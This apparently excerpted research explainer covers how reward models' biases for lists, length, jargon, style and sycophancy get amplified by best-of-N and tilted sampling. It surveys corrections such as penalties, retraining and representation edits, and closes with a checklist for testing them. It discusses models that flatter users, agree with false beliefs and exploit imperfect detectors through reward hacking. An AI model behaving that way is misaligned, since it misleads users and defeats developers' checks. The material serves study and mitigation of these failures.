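- Jargon means replacing plain words with technical ones, so that "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".
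- Vagueness means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

They again compared the majority vote of three people with the choices of four reward models, using 100 pairs for each feature. All four models were trained on the same preference data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independently trained models would be.

The paper reports that reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, so they predicted what people wanted no better than chance.

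Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly having more of a feature correlated with winning the comparison. Averaged over all five features, including sycophancy, the correlation was moderately positive for a reward model's choices (+0.36) and slightly negative for people's (−0.12).

The training data may explain part of this difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. If a reward model learned exactly these odds, a tilt at λ = 2 would multiply the odds of a list by 3.6 and the odds of jargon by 1.4. The training preference for jargon was mild, so the large disagreement between the reward models and people suggests that the models exaggerated it. Alternatively, the edited answers may have made the jargon more obvious than in the training data, which would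 have put people off.

None of these edits was meant to make an answer false or dangerous, and the length, structure and jargon tests excluded offensive questions. But vagueness alone could do harm in some settings. If someone asks how much paracetamol is safe in a day, "Take care not to exceed a sensible amount" is a poor reply. If a reward model scores it above an answer that gives the limit, tilting will make the limit less likely to appear.

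### When newer reward models penalise length

The best-known complaint about reward models is that they favour long answers. Developers have tried to remove this bias, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer models favour short answers instead.

One study tested for length bias with school mathematics problems. It collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each from a Llama model, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words while keeping them correct. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often with the original and the expanded versions.

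All five reward models showed a statistically significant length bias. DeBERTa, the oldest, picked the correct solution no more often than chance at its original length, but usually picked it once it was lengthened, so it was evidently rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer models were instead less likely to pick the correct solution after it was lengthened, so they could prefer a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one.

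The newer models don't always give long answers lower rewards. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. But those figures combine answers to different prompts, some of which need longer answers, while a tilt only compares answers to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues also made that comparison, using 64 candidate answers to each prompt. Across the five models, the average absolute correlation between length and reward was only 0.10 on general instructions and 0.08 on school mathematics. Ordinary candidates probably differ in length much less than the edited solutions did, so a length bias would have little effect on their relative rewards. A developer should therefore measure length bias on the base model's own answers before assuming that a tilt will produce long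 or short answers.

### Familiar writing styles

Reward models may also respond to the writing style of particular language models. To test this, Fein and colleagues calculated how likely each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others. An answer that was unusually likely under a Qwen model, for example, counted as having that model's style. They compared these measurements with the rewards for 4,800 answers from 24 language models.

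Each reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.12 with ten writing styles, ignoring sign. Every reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of individual models. By the researchers' rough measure, style accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

Malik and colleagues found a related effect when they compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from the language model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models did.

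This bias matters most when a developer chooses among answers from several language models, because one answer may score highest for its familiar style. With a single base model, much of the effect disappears, because a bonus shared by all its answers does not favour any of them over the others. A reward model that favours the base model's style could still promote its more typical answers, including errors it often makes, such as the wrong treaty date in the earlier example.

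### Can style rescue a harmful answer?

Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points for polished presentation, subtracts 0.5 for a subtle error and subtracts 4 for overt harm. If a plain, sound answer scores 0, a polished answer scores 1.0 with a subtle error and −2.5 with overt harm, so only the one with the subtle error outranks the plain answer.

The polished wrong answer also competes with polished sound answers, which score 1.5. As with the better-written harmful answers discussed earlier, rewarding style increases errors only if the base model polishes its wrong answers more often than its sound ones.

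In the table's base model, 85% of answers are sound, 10% contain a subtle error and 5% are overtly harmful. In the "equal polish" column, 30% of each kind of answer is polished. In the "unequal polish" columns, 20% of sound answers and 80% of the other two kinds are polished.

| Method | Subtle errors, equal polish | Subtle errors, unequal polish | Overt harm, unequal polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
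| Tilt, λ = 1 | 6.7% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 4.1% | 12.8% | 0.006% |
| Tilt, λ = 4 | 1.6% | 5.9% | under 0.001% |
| Best-of-4 | 4.7% | 15.8% | under 0.001% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.4% | 4.1% | under 0.001% |

Because subtle errors are polished more often than sound answers, moderate selection makes them more common. Strong selection removes them because polished, sound answers score highest. Errors fall below their original 10% once the selection strength λ exceeds about 2.8. Overt harm almost disappears, even though 80% of it is polished.

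The point values are invented, and real ones can't be calculated from the benchmark accuracies above, which show only which answer scored higher, not by how much. The evidence is also more direct for mathematics than for harmful content. Fein and colleagues varied style and correctness together in a mathematics test and confirmed that style can outweigh an error. For harmful content, the closest evidence is an experiment by Hahm and colleagues, who altered the base model so that its biased answers were better written. Best-of-N then amplified sexism and other biases.

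*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes the 2024 benchmark RM-Bench as testing both sensitivity to subtle changes in content and resistance to style biases. The same design could be applied to severe harm by scoring plain and polished versions of a dangerous answer against plain and polished versions of a safe one. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison, so they neither support nor rule out the claim that approved style can raise the reward for severely harmful content.

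Reward models may have the most trouble with answers whose danger is not obvious from the wording. The starvation diet described earlier, with its tidy headings and reminder to drink water, contains no slur, threat or criminal instruction. The user needs better advice more than a refusal, so a reward model can't rely on the contrast between refusing and complying. The polished diet will score below even a plain warning if the model takes off four points for the danger, but above it if the model takes off only half a point, as it would for a small factual slip.

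## Can the reward be corrected so that tilting stops favouring these harms?

Correcting the reward can stop tilting from making a known harm more common if something other than the original score can detect that harm. Researchers have had most success with length and hedging. Sycophancy is harder to correct because doing so requires information about whether the user is right.

### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

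Suppose a detector flags every answer that shows a harmful behaviour, and the developer subtracts c points from each flagged answer's reward. This multiplies m₁, the mean of exp(λr) among answers with the behaviour, by exp(−λc). It leaves m₀, the mean among the other answers, unchanged. After tilting, the odds of the behaviour are

[p/(1 − p)] × exp(−λc) × m₁/m₀.

These match the base model's odds when

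c = (1/λ) log(m₁/m₀).

If this number is negative, the tilt already makes the behaviour rarer and no penalty is needed.

Shapira and colleagues derive this penalty and prove that, of all the ways to prevent amplification, it keeps the result closest to the original tilted distribution in KL divergence. That divergence has two parts: one depends on how common the behaviour is overall, and the other on the relative probabilities within each of two groups, answers with the behaviour and answers without it. A constant penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group, so the second part is zero. The first part grows as the behaviour's share moves away from its tilted value, so the best penalty lowers the share only to the base rate.

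For the persuasive falsehood in the vaccine example at λ = 2, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 0.90, so the penalty is 1.05. With this penalty, the falsehood stays at 2% of answers instead of rising to 14.4%, and sound answers make up 97.8%.

The guarantee covers only the category the detector flags. If the detector flagged abuse and falsehood together as "harm", a penalty of 0.11 would bring total harm back to 12% at λ = 2. But almost all of that harm would be persuasive falsehood, which would make up 11.9% of answers, nearly six times its original share.

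Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the results may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that prevents amplification on average. In the earlier example, the base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreement scores one point higher than correction on 35% of prompts and one point lower on the rest. At λ = 2, tilting raises the overall rate of agreement to 24.8%, and a single penalty of 0.24 brings it back to 20%. However, the model still agrees 53% of the time on the prompts where agreement scored higher. Separate penalties would hold agreement at 20% on those prompts and reduce the overall rate to 9%.

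Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Best-of-N can respond abruptly to such a penalty because it uses only the ranking of answers by reward. With a penalty of 0.95, the vaccine falsehood still scores just above the sound answers, and best-of-16 returns it 27.6% of the time. With a penalty of 1.05, the falsehood scores just below them, and best-of-16 almost never returns it.

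### What happens when the detector misses some cases

Real detectors make mistakes. Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer can endorse a belief implicitly or through selective framing, and that optimising against a noisy detector may exploit its errors. Tilting exploits them automatically, because a falsehood the detector misses keeps its full reward.

The table shows how common the falsehood becomes if the detector misses a fifth of cases and the developer sets the penalty as if the detector were perfect. The last row shows the result if the developer deletes every flagged answer instead.

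| Correction | Falsehood at λ = 2 | Falsehood at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 55.4% |
| Penalty, perfect detector | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Penalty, detector misses a fifth | 4.8% | 21% |
| Flagged answers deleted, detector misses a fifth | 3.2% | 20% |

The missed cases cause the whole increase. They start at 0.4% of answers and reach almost 20% at λ = 4, while the flagged cases become slightly rarer. A larger penalty can't solve this. If the detector misses a fraction f of cases, and the missed cases score like the rest, deleting everything it flags still leaves the behaviour with f × m₁/m₀ times its original odds. A penalty can therefore prevent amplification only if f is at most m₀/m₁. In this example, the detector could miss up to 12% of falsehoods at λ = 2, but only 1.6% at λ = 4.

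The true limit may be stricter, because the most fluent falsehoods could both escape detection and earn the highest rewards. False alarms would also suppress sound answers. Suppose the detector flagged a tenth of the sound answers, perhaps because they describe a vaccine myth before refuting it. At λ = 2, the penalty would cut these flagged answers from 8.5% to 1.3% of outputs.

### Retraining on edited answers

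Developers can also retrain the reward model so that it stops rewarding the behaviour. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither answer showed a particular bias. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the bias, such as flattery or jargon, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. They mixed in ordinary comparisons to limit side effects.

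On average, the retrained models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their scores on the general benchmark RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these two increases to overcorrection. Retraining made the reward models choose flattery less often than people did. This may help stop a tilt from promoting flattery, even though it increases disagreement with people. But these results come from edited pairs, so they don't show how a tilt would behave.

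This method also requires the developer to know which biases to look for. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find them. Given two answers, a trained model proposes features that might explain the difference in reward. The researchers then add each feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

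Across three reward models, 35–38% of GPT-4o's proposed explanations passed testing, as did 38–48% of those from explainers trained on the test results. He et al. report that retraining a reward model against the biases they found reduced reward hacking on benchmarks and largely preserved its general ability. They retrained only against features that seemed unrelated to an answer's quality, so the correction could miss persuasive falsehoods. For example, a false claim about vaccines might score well because it gives specific figures and a clear mechanism, which would look like signs of quality.

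### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents a prompt and answer as a long vector of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. To find the direction that represents hedging, the researchers averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct versions of the same answers, and scaled the difference to length one. With that direction as p, they replaced h with

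h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If the score is a weighted sum, r = w·h + constant, the change subtracts (w·p)(p·h) from the reward. Here p·h measures how strongly the feature appears in the answer, and w·p measures how much the reward model rewards it. The edit therefore acts as a penalty that grows with the feature's strength, or as a bonus if the reward model had been penalising the feature.

The edit worked well for hedging. Afterwards, each of the five reward models tended to prefer the direct version of an answer when it had ranked the candidates correctly, and the hedged version when it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The method also reduced the preference for options in certain positions in a list, but the improvement was significant for only three models.

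Fein and colleagues tested the length edit with best-of-64 sampling. On general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The selected answers won more length-adjusted comparisons with four of the five reward models. On school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues removed the direction for stated confidence and measured how well a reward model's preferred confidence level correlated with whether it had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell in the two built on Llama, from 0.27 to 0.10 and from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the component along that direction avoided the loss.

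When Fein and colleagues applied the method to sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This would be expected if the reward model represents both simply as agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that avoids this problem by applying only to prompts that contain a false belief, but someone has to identify those prompts first.

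*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same kind of edit. It adjusts the weights w directly and chooses a separate strength for each feature. For each new data set, it corrects the features that most influence the scores. Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three bias benchmarks. On a test where style conflicts with human preference, one model improved from 20% to 56%, while another rose from 23% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing.

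Liu and colleagues also report that editing the reward model reduced sycophancy, both under best-of-N and in training, while judged quality stayed similar. This looks more promising than the earlier result for sycophancy. But a model could also seem less sycophantic if it agreed less with everyone, including users who were right. A fair test would measure how often the model agrees with users who are right as well as with users who are wrong.

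### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

The corrections above each target a particular feature. Pessimistic best-of-N instead lowers the scores of answers that differ from the reward model's usual inputs, on the assumption that the model is least reliable there. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a small network learns to predict part of the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its prediction error is large on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward before choosing the highest-scoring answer.

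The base model was an instruction-tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers at the best value of N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward alone, best N / N = 512 | Reward with penalty, best N / N = 512 | Penalty alone, best N / N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
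| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty reduced overoptimisation on all three tests. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best, because the reward model's scores were unreliable on those problems.

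None of these tests involved harmful answers, although the researchers expect the method to carry over to safety. It should help when a harmful answer is unusual and earns an extreme score, like the falsehood with a reward of +10 in the earlier comparison of sampling methods. It would do little about a harmful answer that is typical of the model. For example, if the vaccine falsehood reads like the model's ordinary explanations, it receives about the same penalty as a sound answer and keeps its advantage. To prevent amplification at λ = 2, the falsehood's penalty would have to be about 1.05 points larger than that of other answers.

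The method could make matters worse when the honest answer is unusual. Suppose a base model almost always responds with an invented court case and rarely with "I don't know of one." If the two responses have equal rewards before the penalty, but the honest one loses 0.5 points for being unusual, tilting at λ = 4 multiplies the odds of an invented case by 7.4.

### Does fixing one bias make another worse?

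Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting a single bias can redirect selection towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Their main evidence is the length-penalty experiment described earlier, in which they trained four models at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points per 100 tokens, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and TriviaQA accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well, but sycophancy did not change significantly.

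The formula for the tilt shows how this can happen. If a developer subtracts c points per token, the frequency of any behaviour b changes with c at the rate

−λ × Cov(b, length),

where the covariance is over the current tilted distribution. A length penalty therefore promotes whatever is more common in short answers. Suppose a hedge adds 20 tokens. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens then costs a hedged answer 0.8 points, and at λ = 1 the odds of a direct answer more than double.

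A length penalty might also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing conflicts in which other readers had judged them at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. When they asked for a simple verdict instead, they found no reliable link between endorsement and length. The link therefore depends on the task, which may help explain why the length penalty did not make the trained models more sycophantic.

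A penalty on a flagged category has a more limited side effect under exact tilting, because it doesn't change the odds among unflagged answers. Suppose one of the 88 percentage points of sound answers in the vaccine example were instead a second kind of falsehood that has a reward of +0.9 and that the detector misses. At λ = 2, it would make up 5.6% of answers without a penalty and 6.4% with a penalty that held the first falsehood at 2%. Most of the probability taken from the first falsehood would go to sound answers. Best-of-N is more vulnerable because penalising the first falsehood moves the second to the top of the ranking. Under best-of-16, the second falsehood's share would rise from 11.0% to 14.9%.

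Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction has succeeded, moved the bias elsewhere or made the selected answers worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, only the base model changes, while the test set, reward model and correction stay the same, yet the outcome of selection changes. Comparing the selected answers before and after the correction can tell these three outcomes apart if the tester measures the features that might have changed.

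Lamparth and colleagues applied a length correction, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, to five reward models. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. However, best-of-N selects among answers to the same prompt, and within individual prompts the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, the within-prompt correlation between length and reward was stronger than before the correction. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 percentage points.

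These results are a good reason to test corrections under selection, but they don't show that every correction creates a new bias. The length penalty experiment used one base model and one reward model, and shorter answers may have been less accurate partly because they left less room for reasoning. Fein and colleagues' edit for length improved the selected answers with four of five reward models. But Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, including that one, and found no test of whether any of them made the selected answers or trained models more confident.

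### Scoring each behaviour separately

Some unwanted incentives are easier to find when a reward is built from named parts. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act. A language model scored each answer on the 89 behaviours most relevant to their experiments, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers fitted the weights to AI models' rankings of the answers.

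The incentive for sycophancy mentioned earlier appeared as a positive weight when Gemma did the ranking, but the weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A developer could see the problem in the Gemma reward and correct it by changing that one weight.

Gaebler and colleagues then used rewards with increasing penalties for sycophancy to select the best answer from a fixed set for each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on the selected answers. They measured how much a model's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like it rather than dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced this difference in all three models, including on arguments, which were not among the types of text used in training. Some difference remained, partly because of errors in the sycophancy scores. If the grader fails to recognise flattery in an answer, the reward can still favour that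 answer even when the penalty is large.

Other experiments found limited evidence of side effects. For example, changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments had little effect on harmfulness. But increasing the reward for fulfilling requests made models both more helpful and more harmful on prompts chosen because helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted.

Persuasive falsehoods would be a harder test because, in these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the same model that graded the answers. If that model had learned a false claim about vaccines as fact, it could write the claim, score it as accurate and rank it first. A rubric can also correct only for the behaviours it includes, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that selection may shift towards one it omits.

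### How to check a correction

A developer can run the same check before and after making a correction.

1. **Sample naturally.** Draw answers from the base model to realistic prompts, without instructing it to flatter or deceive. Seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time, with 95% probability, takes 149 answers. For one that occurs 0.1% of the time, it takes about 3,000.

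2. **Label the behaviour independently.** The people or fact-checking tools that label the answers should not see the rewards, and the detector used for the penalty should not supply the labels. Reviewers should look closely at high-scoring answers that the detector did not flag, because those are the misses that selection will promote.

3. **Compare the rewards, including the highest ones.** For each prompt, calculate the reward gap, then compare m₁ and m₀ at the planned λ. For best-of-N, check how common the behaviour is among the top 1/N of answers. In the vaccine example, the falsehood makes up 2% of all answers but 32% of the top sixteenth.

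4. **Count the behaviour as selection gets stronger.** Run the actual sampler at several values of λ or N, including some above the planned setting, and label the answers it returns. Predictions from base answers become unreliable at high strengths. In the vaccine example at λ = 4, a few falsehoods carry so much weight that 1,000 base answers are only about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones. Finding no cases in 1,000 answers is also consistent with a base rate of 0.3%, which the same tilt could raise to about 15%.

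5. **Look for new problems.** Count each kind of harm separately, and report results for prompts where the harmful answer scores higher as well as the overall average. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a base model from a different family. For sycophancy, the prompts should include users who are right, so that the test can reveal a correction that has simply taught the reward model to prefer disagreement.
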